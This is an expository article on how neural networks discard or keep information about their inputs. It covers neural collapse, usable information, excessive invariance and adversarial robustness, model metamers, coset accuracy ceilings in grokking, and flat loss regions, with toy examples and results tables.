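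| Network | Hidden layers invertible? | Error (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | no | 24.7 | 26 |
| RevNet, 56 layers | no | 25.2 | 28 |
| i-RevNet, widened | yes | 24.7 | 181 |
| i-RevNet, constant size | yes | 26.7 | 29 |

The widened i-RevNet matched the ResNet's error but needed about seven times as many weights. The constant-size i-RevNet had about as many weights as the ResNet, and its error was two percentage points higher. The higher error may come from keeping all the information, but Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to narrower early layers, and they did not try many settings. The constant-size i-RevNet's training loss fell at nearly the same rate as the ResNet's.

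Ordinary residual networks can also avoid merging inputs. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) showed in *Invertible Residual Networks* that such a block merges nothing if g always changes by less than its input does. Two inputs that are 1 apart then receive corrections that differ by less than 1, so the corrections can't cancel the original difference.

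Without the limit, a block can merge distinct inputs. If g(x) = −ReLU(x), the block outputs zero for every positive number. If g(x) = −0.9 · ReLU(x), which is within the limit, it outputs 0.1x for positive x, so positive numbers stay distinct. Behrmann and colleagues enforced the limit by scaling down the weights during training. Their networks classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images about as well as ordinary residual networks.

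*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) reports reconstructing CIFAR-10 images from the final invertible block of a 110-layer classifier with an error of about 10^-6. Rounding errors could in principle spoil the inversion of a deep network, but they had little effect here.

A single accurate network with invertible hidden layers shows that a classifier can generalise without discarding information about the input in those layers. The i-RevNet results show this on a task with a thousand classes and more than a million training images. They do not rule out that discarding information can help, for example by reducing the number of weights or training examples a network needs. Moving similar inputs closer together, as Jacobsen and colleagues observed in their invertible layers, may also help.

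The i-RevNets also merge images after their last invertible block. In the constant-size version, that block outputs 150,528 numbers, as many as there are in the image. The network averages them over all positions, which leaves 3,072, then applies ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores. It then picks one label, which merges images as in any classifier.

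## Inputs pushed close together without being merged

A network can keep every input distinct but make some differences too small for later layers to use. Suppose a layer moves each of the eight inputs in the toy case 99% of the way towards the average of its class. Inputs 0 to 3 average 1.5, so they become 1.485, 1.495, 1.505 and 1.515. Inputs 4 to 7 become 5.485, 5.495, 5.505 and 5.515. The layer merges nothing, so its output still holds 3 bits about the input. But if the next layer rounds this output to one decimal place, it gets either 1.5 or 5.5, which is only 1 bit, the same as it would get from function A.

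Image classifiers do something similar when training goes on for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that kept training after they had labelled practically every training image correctly. They looked at the last-layer features, which are the activations just before the class scores, and found four properties that became more exact as training continued:

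1. The features of training images in one class gather around their class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.
3. The weights that compute the score for each class line up with that class's average.
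4. The network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

They called this neural collapse. They also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the last layer minimises squared error or maximises the margin between classes for the features it receives. Only the first property involves pushing inputs together.

### Measuring the collapse

Within-class variation is the average squared distance from a feature to its class average. Between-class variation is the average squared distance from the class averages to the overall average. Dividing the first by the second measures how tightly each class is clustered relative to the distance between classes. For the original eight inputs, the class averages are 1.5 and 5.5 and the overall average is 3.5, so the ratio is 1.25 / 4, or 0.31.

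| Features of the eight inputs | Within-class variation | Between-class variation | Ratio | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs themselves | 1.25 | 4 | 0.31 | 8 |
| Each input divided by 100 | 0.000125 | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 8 |
| Each input moved 99% towards its class average | 0.000125 | 4 | 0.00003 | 8 |
| Function A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing every input by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, and a later layer can undo the division by multiplying by 100. In the third row, multiplying by 100 would restore the spacing within each class but would also put the classes 400 apart.

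For features with several dimensions, Papyan and colleagues use Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C. Σ_W and Σ_B are the matrices of within-class and between-class variation, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. This measure ignores any direction in which the class averages agree. Suppose one class has features (2, 10) and (2, −10), and the other has (−2, 10) and (−2, −10). The measure is 0, although the two features in each class are 20 apart. Dividing the total within-class variation by the total between-class variation gives 100 / 4 = 25. So the first measure can be near zero even when the features of a class are far apart.

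### The case that collapse helps

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections. For each of the 21 combinations, they compared test accuracy when the training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. It rose in 18 combinations and fell in three, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. These are some of the larger changes:

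| Images | Network | Test accuracy at zero training error (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | DenseNet | 67.79 | 70.81 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 |
| SVHN | ResNet | 94.64 | 95.70 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 |

The networks also became more robust, so it took a larger change to a test image to flip their label for it. Papyan and colleagues conclude that collapse improves generalisation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of a different kind of collapse, still describes neural collapse as able to improve generalisation.

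The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination and kept the network with the best test error in the last epoch, which biases the comparison in favour of the end of training. The weights also changed in other ways during that time, so collapse may not have caused the gains.

A more recent theory gives a reason why collapsed features could help. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap between test and training loss using the number of directions that the features occupy at each layer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the square of the bound is a sum over layers of

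(inputs + outputs) × directions / n

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs contributes about 10 if its incoming features fill all 512 directions. It contributes only 0.18 if they occupy nine, which is all that ten fully collapsed classes need. The count of directions depends partly on the unknown source of new data, however. To compute the bound from training data alone, Li and Xu need a further condition, and they leave open the question of when learned features satisfy it.

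Comparisons of trained networks are harder to interpret. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) measured the effective dimension of features in 52 ImageNet classifiers. This is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction, so it equals the number of directions when all have equal variance. More accurate networks tended to reduce the effective dimension more between their first and last layers (a correlation of −0.65 between accuracy and the logarithm of the last-to-first ratio), but they also tended to have a higher effective dimension in the last layer (a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy).

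The second correlation may be compatible with neural collapse, because ten fully collapsed and equally spaced classes have an effective dimension of 9. In 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, the final effective dimension was only 1.9 to 4.2, and it was highest in the most accurate network. A rise in effective dimension could therefore be a move towards the second property of neural collapse. Yadav's correlations involve accuracy, not the generalisation gap, and the networks differ in design as well as geometry.

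### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Most of this evidence for collapse comes from the images that the network trained on. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish three things that the term could mean as training continues indefinitely:

- Training collapse: the features of every training image converge to one point for its class.
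- Weak test collapse: the features of every new image converge to one of these few points, which may be the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: the features of every new image converge to the point for its most probable label.

Strong test collapse would guarantee good predictions, but it is an unrealistic requirement. It must hold for training sets of every size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could.

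The other two kinds, weak test collapse and training collapse, are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. We can give any network weak test collapse without changing its predictions by adding layers that replace its features with its chosen label. A network can show training collapse and still answer at random on new images. Hui and colleagues expect training collapse for any training set with at least two labels, which would include the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. A network that stops training before completing one pass through its data doesn't fit that data, so it can't show training collapse, but Hui and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks performed as well as networks that had fitted their training data.

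They then trained several classifier designs on five image datasets for 80,000 steps. They measured the ratio of total within-class to total between-class variation, separately for training and test images. The training ratio became small in many cases, though it stayed clearly above zero in some runs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The test ratio never came close to zero.

When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test ratio fell and the training ratio rose. The networks with the least data had therefore collapsed most on their training images, and they also generalised worst. Hui and colleagues point out that they stopped training at a fixed low loss, and that the training ratio might reach zero for every sample size if training never stopped. They also caution against reading much into the fall in the test ratio, because a network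 that makes fewer test errors almost has to have less scattered features.

### Collapse and a second task

Collapse can hide differences that matter for another task. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common classes into two groups of five, and the features of all images, including new ones, collapse to two points. A classifier using only these features can predict only one class per point, so its accuracy on the original ten classes can't exceed 20%.

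Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this example by training networks on two broad classes and then retraining them on the finer ones.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First task | odd or even digit | vehicle or animal |
| Training images, first task | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Second task | ten digits | eight kinds of vehicle and animal |
| Training images, second task | 500 | 10,000 |
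| Test images, second task | 100 | 2,000 |

They saved copies of each network at different stages of the first task, then trained each copy on the second. On both image collections, copies that showed more training collapse reached lower test accuracy on the second task. The 20% ceiling did not apply, because training on the second task adjusted all the weights and could separate the features again.

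The result fits the idea that collapse makes differences harder to recover, but the more collapsed copies had presumably also trained for longer on the first task. Long training might make a network harder to retrain for other reasons. The MNIST result is also imprecise, since one image out of 100 changes the accuracy by a percentage point. The experiment does not show that collapse hurt performance on the first task, which did not require telling a frog from a horse.

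### Networks that predict numbers

Regression networks predict numbers, such as the forces a robot's joints should apply, instead of classes. Few inputs share exactly the same target, so pushing inputs together is riskier than in classification. In regression collapse, the features lie almost entirely in a subspace with one dimension for each number predicted.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found this in several of the later layers of networks that control simulated robots, steer a simulated car or estimate a person's age from a photograph. The gap between training and test loss was small in the collapsed networks. The features could also span fewer directions than there were targets. For example, when the targets were four timings of the same computation, which rise and fall together, the features spanned only one direction.

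Rangamani and Unal's comparison doesn't support their claim that collapse promotes generalisation. They trained the driving network with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With little or no weight decay, the networks did not collapse but still reached low training and test losses.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) reports that collapsed regression networks have higher test error than uncollapsed ones. The paper explains this using the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position among them. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through a plane. The paper estimates the features' intrinsic dimension from each feature's distances to its two nearest neighbours, then compares it with the intrinsic dimension of the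 targets.

| Features compared with targets | Amount and quality of data | As the dimension of the features rises |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer dimensions | any | training and test error both fall |
| At least as many | plentiful and clean | test error keeps falling |
| At least as many | scarce or noisy | test error rises after a minimum near equal dimensions |

Weight decay can produce the case in the first row. In a simplified model that treats the features as free variables, the network drops any direction of the targets whose variance is no larger than the product of the penalties on the features and on the last layer's weights. If two unrelated targets have variances of 1 and 0.01 and the product is 0.02, the best solution drops the second target.

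Dong and colleagues also prove that a smooth function can't map features onto a set of targets that has more dimensions than the features. The predictions therefore can't all be perfect, but they could still be good, because a curve that zigzags tightly enough comes close to every point of a square. This makes the measured errors stronger evidence than the theorem.

The two studies mostly measure different quantities in different regimes. Rangamani and Unal report a small gap, which is compatible with the high test error that Dong and colleagues found. Rangamani and Unal also got collapsed networks with higher training and test losses when they used too much weight decay on an artificial task, which agrees with the first row of the table. The remaining disagreement is about whether collapse itself helps, and neither study isolates its effect. Dong and colleagues call their evidence correlational,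 since weight decay, dropout and depth affect more than the dimension of the features.

The last row of the table does give limited support to compression. When data are scarce or noisy, extra dimensions let the network fit chance patterns in the sample, and the best networks had about as many dimensions as their targets.

### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information can't distinguish the original eight inputs from the tightly gathered ones, because it assumes that whoever reads the output can exploit any difference, however small. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure only what a chosen family of decoders can extract. A decoder turns each value of X into label probabilities, and its average cost is its cross-entropy loss in bits. For a family V, usable information is

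I_V(X → Y) = lowest average cost without seeing X − lowest average cost when seeing X

If V contains every possible decoder, this is the ordinary mutual information. With linear decoders and a numerical target, it is R² times the target's variance, up to a choice of units.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the original, although someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations, which may hold a lot of information about the label but little usable information if the label depends on the activations in a highly nonlinear way.

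In the toy case, suppose the label is whether the input is odd, and the decoders can only compare a number with one threshold and give fixed probabilities on each side. With the input itself, they get at most 0.14 bits about the label, by separating either 0 or 7 from the rest. With function B's output, they get the full 1 bit, so B raises the usable information even though it merges inputs. But a function that reorders the inputs, with the four even numbers first, also gives these decoders 1 bit without merging any inputs.

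### Removing usable but irrelevant information

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) turns this measure into a training objective. Like the original information bottleneck, the objective rewards information about the label and penalises the rest, but it counts only information that decoders in V can use.

To measure the irrelevant part, they take the inputs of one class and give them arbitrary new labels. In the toy case, inputs 0 to 3 might get the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. If a decoder can predict these, it can tell apart inputs that share a true label. Training then minimises

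−I_V(Z → Y) + β · (average usable information about arbitrary labels within each class)

where Z is the representation and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, extra decoders learn to predict the arbitrary labels while the encoder learns to make them fail.

Dubois and colleagues prove that this can guarantee generalisation. They assume that each input has one correct label, that Z gives V as much usable information about the label as any representation could, and that V can use no other information in Z. Under these assumptions, every decoder in V that minimises the training loss also achieves the best possible loss on new data.

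With training inputs 0, 3, 5 and 6, a decoder that can look up each original input separately could get these four right and the other four wrong. If it instead receives the gathered values to one decimal place, it has to treat 1 and 2 the same as 0 and 3, so getting the training inputs right means getting all eight right. The encoder hasn't merged any inputs, but this decoder can't use the differences that remain.

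The theorem's conditions apply to all inputs, but training uses only a sample of them. The memorising encoder satisfies both conditions on its training sample but fails on new inputs. The theorem therefore describes a representation worth aiming for, but training may not find it.

Dubois and colleagues illustrated the difference with 200 MNIST digits and the task of telling odd from even. They tried to train a classifier that did well on the training images and badly on test images. They succeeded with features from ordinary training, but with features from their objective, the chosen family contained no such classifier. Across 562 networks, they also found that having less usable irrelevant information in the hidden layers correlated strongly with better generalisation. This correlation supports compression more directly than a fall in I(X; T) does, because the measure excludes information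 about the label and depends on what later layers can do. However, the networks may also differ in other ways.

### Both measures across layers

In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, Cheong (2025) trained a larger and a smaller convolutional network on each of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with the training sets cut to the size of the test sets. Cheong measured collapse and usable information in three hidden layers after every epoch. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

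| Network and images | Test accuracy (%) | Did the extra collapse on training images follow the generalisation gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 75.3 | weakly, if at all |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | yes, in the second and third layers |
| Larger, Fashion-MNIST | 91.0 | weakly, if at all |
| Smaller, Fashion-MNIST | 88.4 | weakly, if at all |

Features of the same class clustered more tightly in deeper layers. From early in training, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation shrank by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next. This ratio was lower for training images than for test images.

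To measure usable information, Cheong let V be all networks with the same design as the layers after the one being read, and trained new decoders from V after each epoch. In the larger network, decoders could predict arbitrary labels almost perfectly from the first two layers but not from the third. Those reading the third layer did about equally badly on training and test images, even though the network's own accuracy on the two was very different. Usable irrelevant information had no compression phase in any network, and it rose during training in some layers of the smaller network. The smaller network compressed more overall by this measure but had lower test accuracy on both image collections.

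Cheong concludes that compression is common and increases with depth, but that networks don't need it to generalise. The experiments support the first part better than the second. All four networks compressed by the third layer, so none of them generalised without compression. Depth also affects the measurement itself, because a decoder for a deeper layer has fewer layers of its own and can extract less. Cheong notes this and adds that both networks narrow towards the output, which may account for some of the compression. The decoders for the test images trained on those same images, so a powerful decoder could score well by memorising them.

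## Merging that removes what the label depends on

Whether a network can safely discard a detail depends on the data it will be used on. Suppose each input in the toy case comes with a coloured dot, red if the number is at least 4 and blue otherwise. A network that outputs only the colour of the dot loses no label information on this data, and it labels every input correctly, both in training and on any test set from the same source. But if someone puts a red dot on a 2, the network gives it the same output as a 6. Test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because no test input has a dot of the wrong colour.

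Invariance to changes that never alter the label can help a network generalise. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call invariance excessive when it extends to changes that do alter the label. The network then makes an invariance-based error, in which two inputs that people would label differently produce the same output, or the same activations at some layer. Ordinary adversarial examples involve the opposite error, in which a change too small for people to notice changes the network's label.

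### Why one sufficient cue is enough

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the cross-entropy loss. Once a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1 on every training example, the loss is near zero, so using more cues can hardly lower it.

Write S for the class scores and N for everything else about the input, so that S and N together determine the input. The label information then splits into two parts:

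I(Y; X) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; N | S)

In the example with dots, S is the colour and N is the number. The first term is already the full 1 bit, so the second must be zero, even though the number alone also carries that bit. Training on cross-entropy increases only the first term, so it does not push a network that already uses the dot to use the number as well.

The same thing can happen without an artificial cue. Suppose inputs lie on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 10, and the label is which sphere a point is on. A classifier could ignore the last coordinate and calculate the distance from the centre using the other 99. This lowers the calculated distance for a typical point by only about 0.5%, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. But changing the last coordinate of an inner point from about 0.1 to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere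 without changing the classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed on a similar task that such a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on sampled points, although moving points along the ignored coordinate reduces its accuracy to chance.

### Changing an image while its class scores stay fixed

To look for such errors in image classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues modified the i-RevNet, whose hidden layers never merge distinct inputs. They made the last layer invertible too, and it outputs as many numbers as the image contains. For ImageNet, the classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. Its error was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18, two standard networks.

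They then took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to get a new image. By construction, it had exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first image, but it looked like the second. The same swap worked on MNIST digits. An ordinary ResNet152 can't run backwards, so they instead adjusted an image's pixels over 3,000 steps until its scores approximately matched those of a different image. The adjusted image could still show almost anything.

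Matching all the scores is stronger evidence than matching only the label. Any classifier that makes mistakes gives the same label to some images of different classes, so such pairs are easy to find. Here the images share the network's whole output, including its confidence in each class.

These images did not lower the test accuracy, because such combinations of scores and ignored numbers rarely or never occur in the test data. On MNIST, a separate classifier that used only the ignored numbers had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the class scores. The ignored numbers therefore contained enough information to identify the digit, although the network did not use them to classify it.

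### Penalising unused evidence

Jacobsen and colleagues propose a modified loss that trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network learns to make that classifier fail. Another term pushes the ignored numbers to be independent of the scores. With the coloured dots, the network would then have to include both the colour and the number in its scores, since either one would reveal the label if left among the ignored numbers.

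On MNIST, swapping the ignored numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The test error was practically unchanged at 0.38%, while the training error rose from zero to 0.37%, so the generalisation gap almost disappeared. The paper describes this as less overfitting, although the network was no better at labelling new digits.

The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the ignored numbers still contained much information about the digit. The paper proves that the scores keep all the label information under certain changes in the data, but the proof requires the ignored numbers to contain no label information.

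A further experiment tested the idea behind the coloured dots on modified versions of MNIST. In one, each training image had an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table shows the percentage of errors.

| Network and loss | Pixel present | Pixel removed | Texture matches digit | Texture random |
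|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 73.80 | 0.00 | 87.83 |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 57.09 | 0.18 | 73.71 |
| Invertible, modified loss | 0.02 | 34.73 | 0.53 | 59.99 |

The modified loss reduced the invertible network's error by 22 percentage points when the pixel disappeared and by 14 when the textures were random. The network still mislabelled more than a third of the digits, although the same kind of network labels them almost perfectly when trained without the extra cue.

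### Digits that people read differently

Many defences against adversarial examples aim to keep a network's label the same when the input changes slightly. In adversarial training, for example, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most misleads the network, and the network then trains on the altered image with its original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether such defences also make networks insensitive to changes that should alter the label.

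Researchers altered 100 MNIST test digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each one, a program searched images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the closest match and changed the original towards it. One version of the program changed as few pixels as possible, about 25 on average when it succeeded. The other could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The version that changed few pixels succeeded on 55 images, and the other succeeded on 21 with the 0.3 limit and 37 with the 0.4 limit. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, the success rate at the 0.4 limit was 88%.

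The next table shows how often networks agreed with people's new labels on the successful images. All of these networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Network | Few pixels changed (%) | All pixels, up to 0.3 (%) | All pixels, up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarially trained, limited Euclidean distance | 27 | 5 | 19 |
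| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47 | 0 | 8 |

With so few images, one digit shifts the percentages by two to five points, but the ordinary network did best in every column. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, and the larger the changes, the less the networks agreed with people. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such training makes networks more vulnerable to invariance-based errors.

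Some of these changes are larger than the defence was meant to withstand. But another network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct label. The proof is valid, but for many altered images it guaranteed a label that was now wrong. The network kept the original label for 96% of the 100 images altered within this limit, but it agreed with people on only about 60% of them, and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

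The toy case shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 2 and 7, and training forces the network to give every number within 2 of a training input that input's label. The network then gives 4 the label of 2, which is wrong. If the data source never produces a 4, the test accuracy is still perfect. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST has gaps like this, because its digits are all centred and straightened. MNIST also contains cues that survive large changes to an image but don't define a digit. For example, an image with many bright pixels is likely to be an 8.

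A smaller limit would avoid the error at 4, but no single limit is right for images. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that people could not see. A network that ignores all changes of that size must miss the pineapple, while one that responds to some of them may respond to the noise. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because with it we could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

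Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

### Searching for merged inputs with model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. To make a model metamer, they record the activations that a natural image produces at one layer, then adjust the pixels of a random noise image over 24,000 steps to match those activations. If the match is close, the later layers also respond in nearly the same way to both images.

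They made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 categories and asked people to name the category. They tested ten standard networks, including AlexNet and ResNet50. Five of the ten had trained on larger collections than ImageNet. People easily recognised metamers from the first layers, because these looked much like the original photographs. They recognised fewer from deeper layers and were close to chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. In a laboratory pilot, people had named about 89% of natural images correctly. The networks recognised their own metamers about as well as the photographs. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same pattern, and their metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

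Changes to training or design had different effects on the image networks:

| Change | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised training, without labels | near chance in the last layers, sometimes better in the middle |
| Training on images with altered textures | no improvement |
| Training on images with random small changes | less improvement than adversarial training |
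| Adversarial training | clearly better, but worse than natural images in late layers |
| Design that reduces distortion when layers shrink the image | much better in the middle, little change at the end |

The benefit of adversarial training is compatible with the results on altered digits because the two experiments test different kinds of merging. Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes that leave the label the same, while a metamer can differ from the original by any amount as long as the activations match. Adversarial training can therefore make a network give the same label to too many of the images near each original, while making its deeper activations more faithful to what people see. However, more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant.

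Metamers are weaker evidence of harmful merging than the images with swapped content. A picture that looks like noise doesn't belong to another class, so giving it the same activations as a photograph of a cat loses no information about the labels of real photographs. The activations also match only approximately, so the network may still represent the two inputs slightly differently. The search finds only some of the possible metamers, and *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, a study of models of human vision, warns that the method of generating them can strongly affect the results.

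Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people also failed to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has many invariances of its own, which the task doesn't require. We would expect this if many different functions fit the training data.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by matching one image to the activations of several networks in turn. In the toy case, the input 1 shares a cell with 0, 2 and 3 under function A, and with 3, 5 and 7 under function B. Only 3 shares a cell with it under both, so matching more functions leaves fewer possible inputs. Matching four convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, where matching a single network did not, but the method failed with four ordinary vision transformers. Other networks,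 not people, judged whether the images were recognisable. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, while *MAME* uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### A ceiling on accuracy from merged cosets

In all these cases, the damage depends on how the data might change. For some mathematical tasks, we can calculate the damage exactly. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, train networks to combine two elements of a finite group. Grokking is a network's sudden success on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. A small example of a finite group is the cyclic group of the numbers 0 to 5, where addition wraps around after 5, so 4 + 5 = 3. The network receives two of these numbers and must output their sum.

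The classifier first turns each number into an embedding, a list of values that its later layers use. Suppose the embedding can contain only one frequency k, so that it represents the number x by cos(2πkx/6) and sin(2πkx/6), a point on a circle. With k = 1, the six numbers are at six different points. With k = 2, adding 1 to x moves the point a third of the way around the circle, so 0 and 3 land on the same point, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. These pairs are called cosets.

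If the first number is 0 or 3 and the second is 1 or 4, the four possible sums modulo 6 are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 4 = 4, 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 + 4 = 1. The network has to give all four pairs the same answer, so it gets at most two right. The same is true for each of the nine pairs of cosets, so accuracy over all 36 input pairs is at most 18/36, or one half.

| Frequency k | Numbers that share an embedding | Highest possible accuracy | Label information loss (bits) |
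|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| 0 | all six | 1/6 | 2.6 |

For this task the accuracy ceiling is 1 divided by the size of a coset, regardless of the network's depth or training time. An embedding with both k = 2 and k = 3 has a ceiling of 1, because no two numbers share both points. The ceiling also depends on the task. If the network only had to classify the sum as odd or even, the cosets for k = 3 would allow perfect accuracy, while those for k = 2 would still limit it to one half.

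Jeong and colleagues tested the ceiling in 163 settings, with seventeen groups and four tasks. No network's final accuracy exceeded the ceiling for its own test pairs. In settings where elements merged, final accuracy differed from the ceiling over all pairs by an average of 3% of that ceiling. Their main example is the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. An embedding that keeps only whether a reordering is even or odd merges the elements into two cosets of 60, which gives a ceiling of 1/60. In each of the ten runs, the network got 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, or about 1.7%.

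This kind of merging also limits training accuracy. In a related run, an embedding based on the same two cosets reached about 1.6% accuracy in training and 1.7% on test pairs, so the generalisation gap was close to zero even though the network was almost always wrong.

For the same group, a smaller representation can help without merging any elements. The unrestricted network fitted its training pairs after about 390 steps but took about 64,000 to reach 95% test accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues limited the embeddings and output weights to 16 of the 120 available dimensions, chosen from the group's structure so that all elements stayed distinct, the network reached 95% test accuracy in only 150 steps. A random choice of 16 dimensions almost surely keeps the elements distinct too, but with that choice the network fitted only 14% of its training pairs and did no better than guessing on new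 ones.

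## Merged inputs and flat regions of the training loss

Many settings of a network's parameters (its weights and biases) can fit the same training data, but these settings may treat new inputs differently. Merging might affect which of them training finds. Hebbar (2022) argued in the AI Alignment Forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that merging creates flat regions of the training loss, where the parameters can change without worsening the fit, and that training tends to end in such regions.

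The argument uses the output gradient for each input, which lists how the network's output for that input changes with each parameter. Gradients are linearly dependent if at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Inputs that merge at a layer have output gradients that agree for every later parameter | proved |
| This agreement makes the gradients more likely to be linearly dependent | proved only in special cases |
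| Dependence leaves room for more directions in which the parameters can move without changing any training output | proved |
| Training is more likely to end where there are more such directions | conjecture |
| Networks found there generalise better | conjecture |

Hebbar's post does not argue for the last step, but without it the argument says nothing about generalisation.

### The matrix of output gradients

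Suppose a network has N parameters, one numerical output and k training inputs. The matrix G has one column per training input, containing that input's output gradient. Its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The zero-loss set consists of all parameter settings that reproduce every training target exactly. Where this set is smooth,

dimension of the zero-loss set ≤ N − rank(G)

Moving along the set leaves every training output unchanged, so the movement must be perpendicular to every column of G. The columns span rank(G) dimensions, so the set has at most N − rank(G) dimensions. If all k columns are linearly independent, the set has N − k dimensions. It can have more only if the columns are linearly dependent.

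A network with three parameters is enough to show this. Its first layer turns two numbers into t = w·x₁ + x₂, and its output is b·t + d. When w, b and d all equal 1, the inputs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) all give t = 4, so they merge and the output for each is 5. Suppose the target for all three inputs is also 5.

| Input | Gradient for w | Gradient for b | Gradient for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
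| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |

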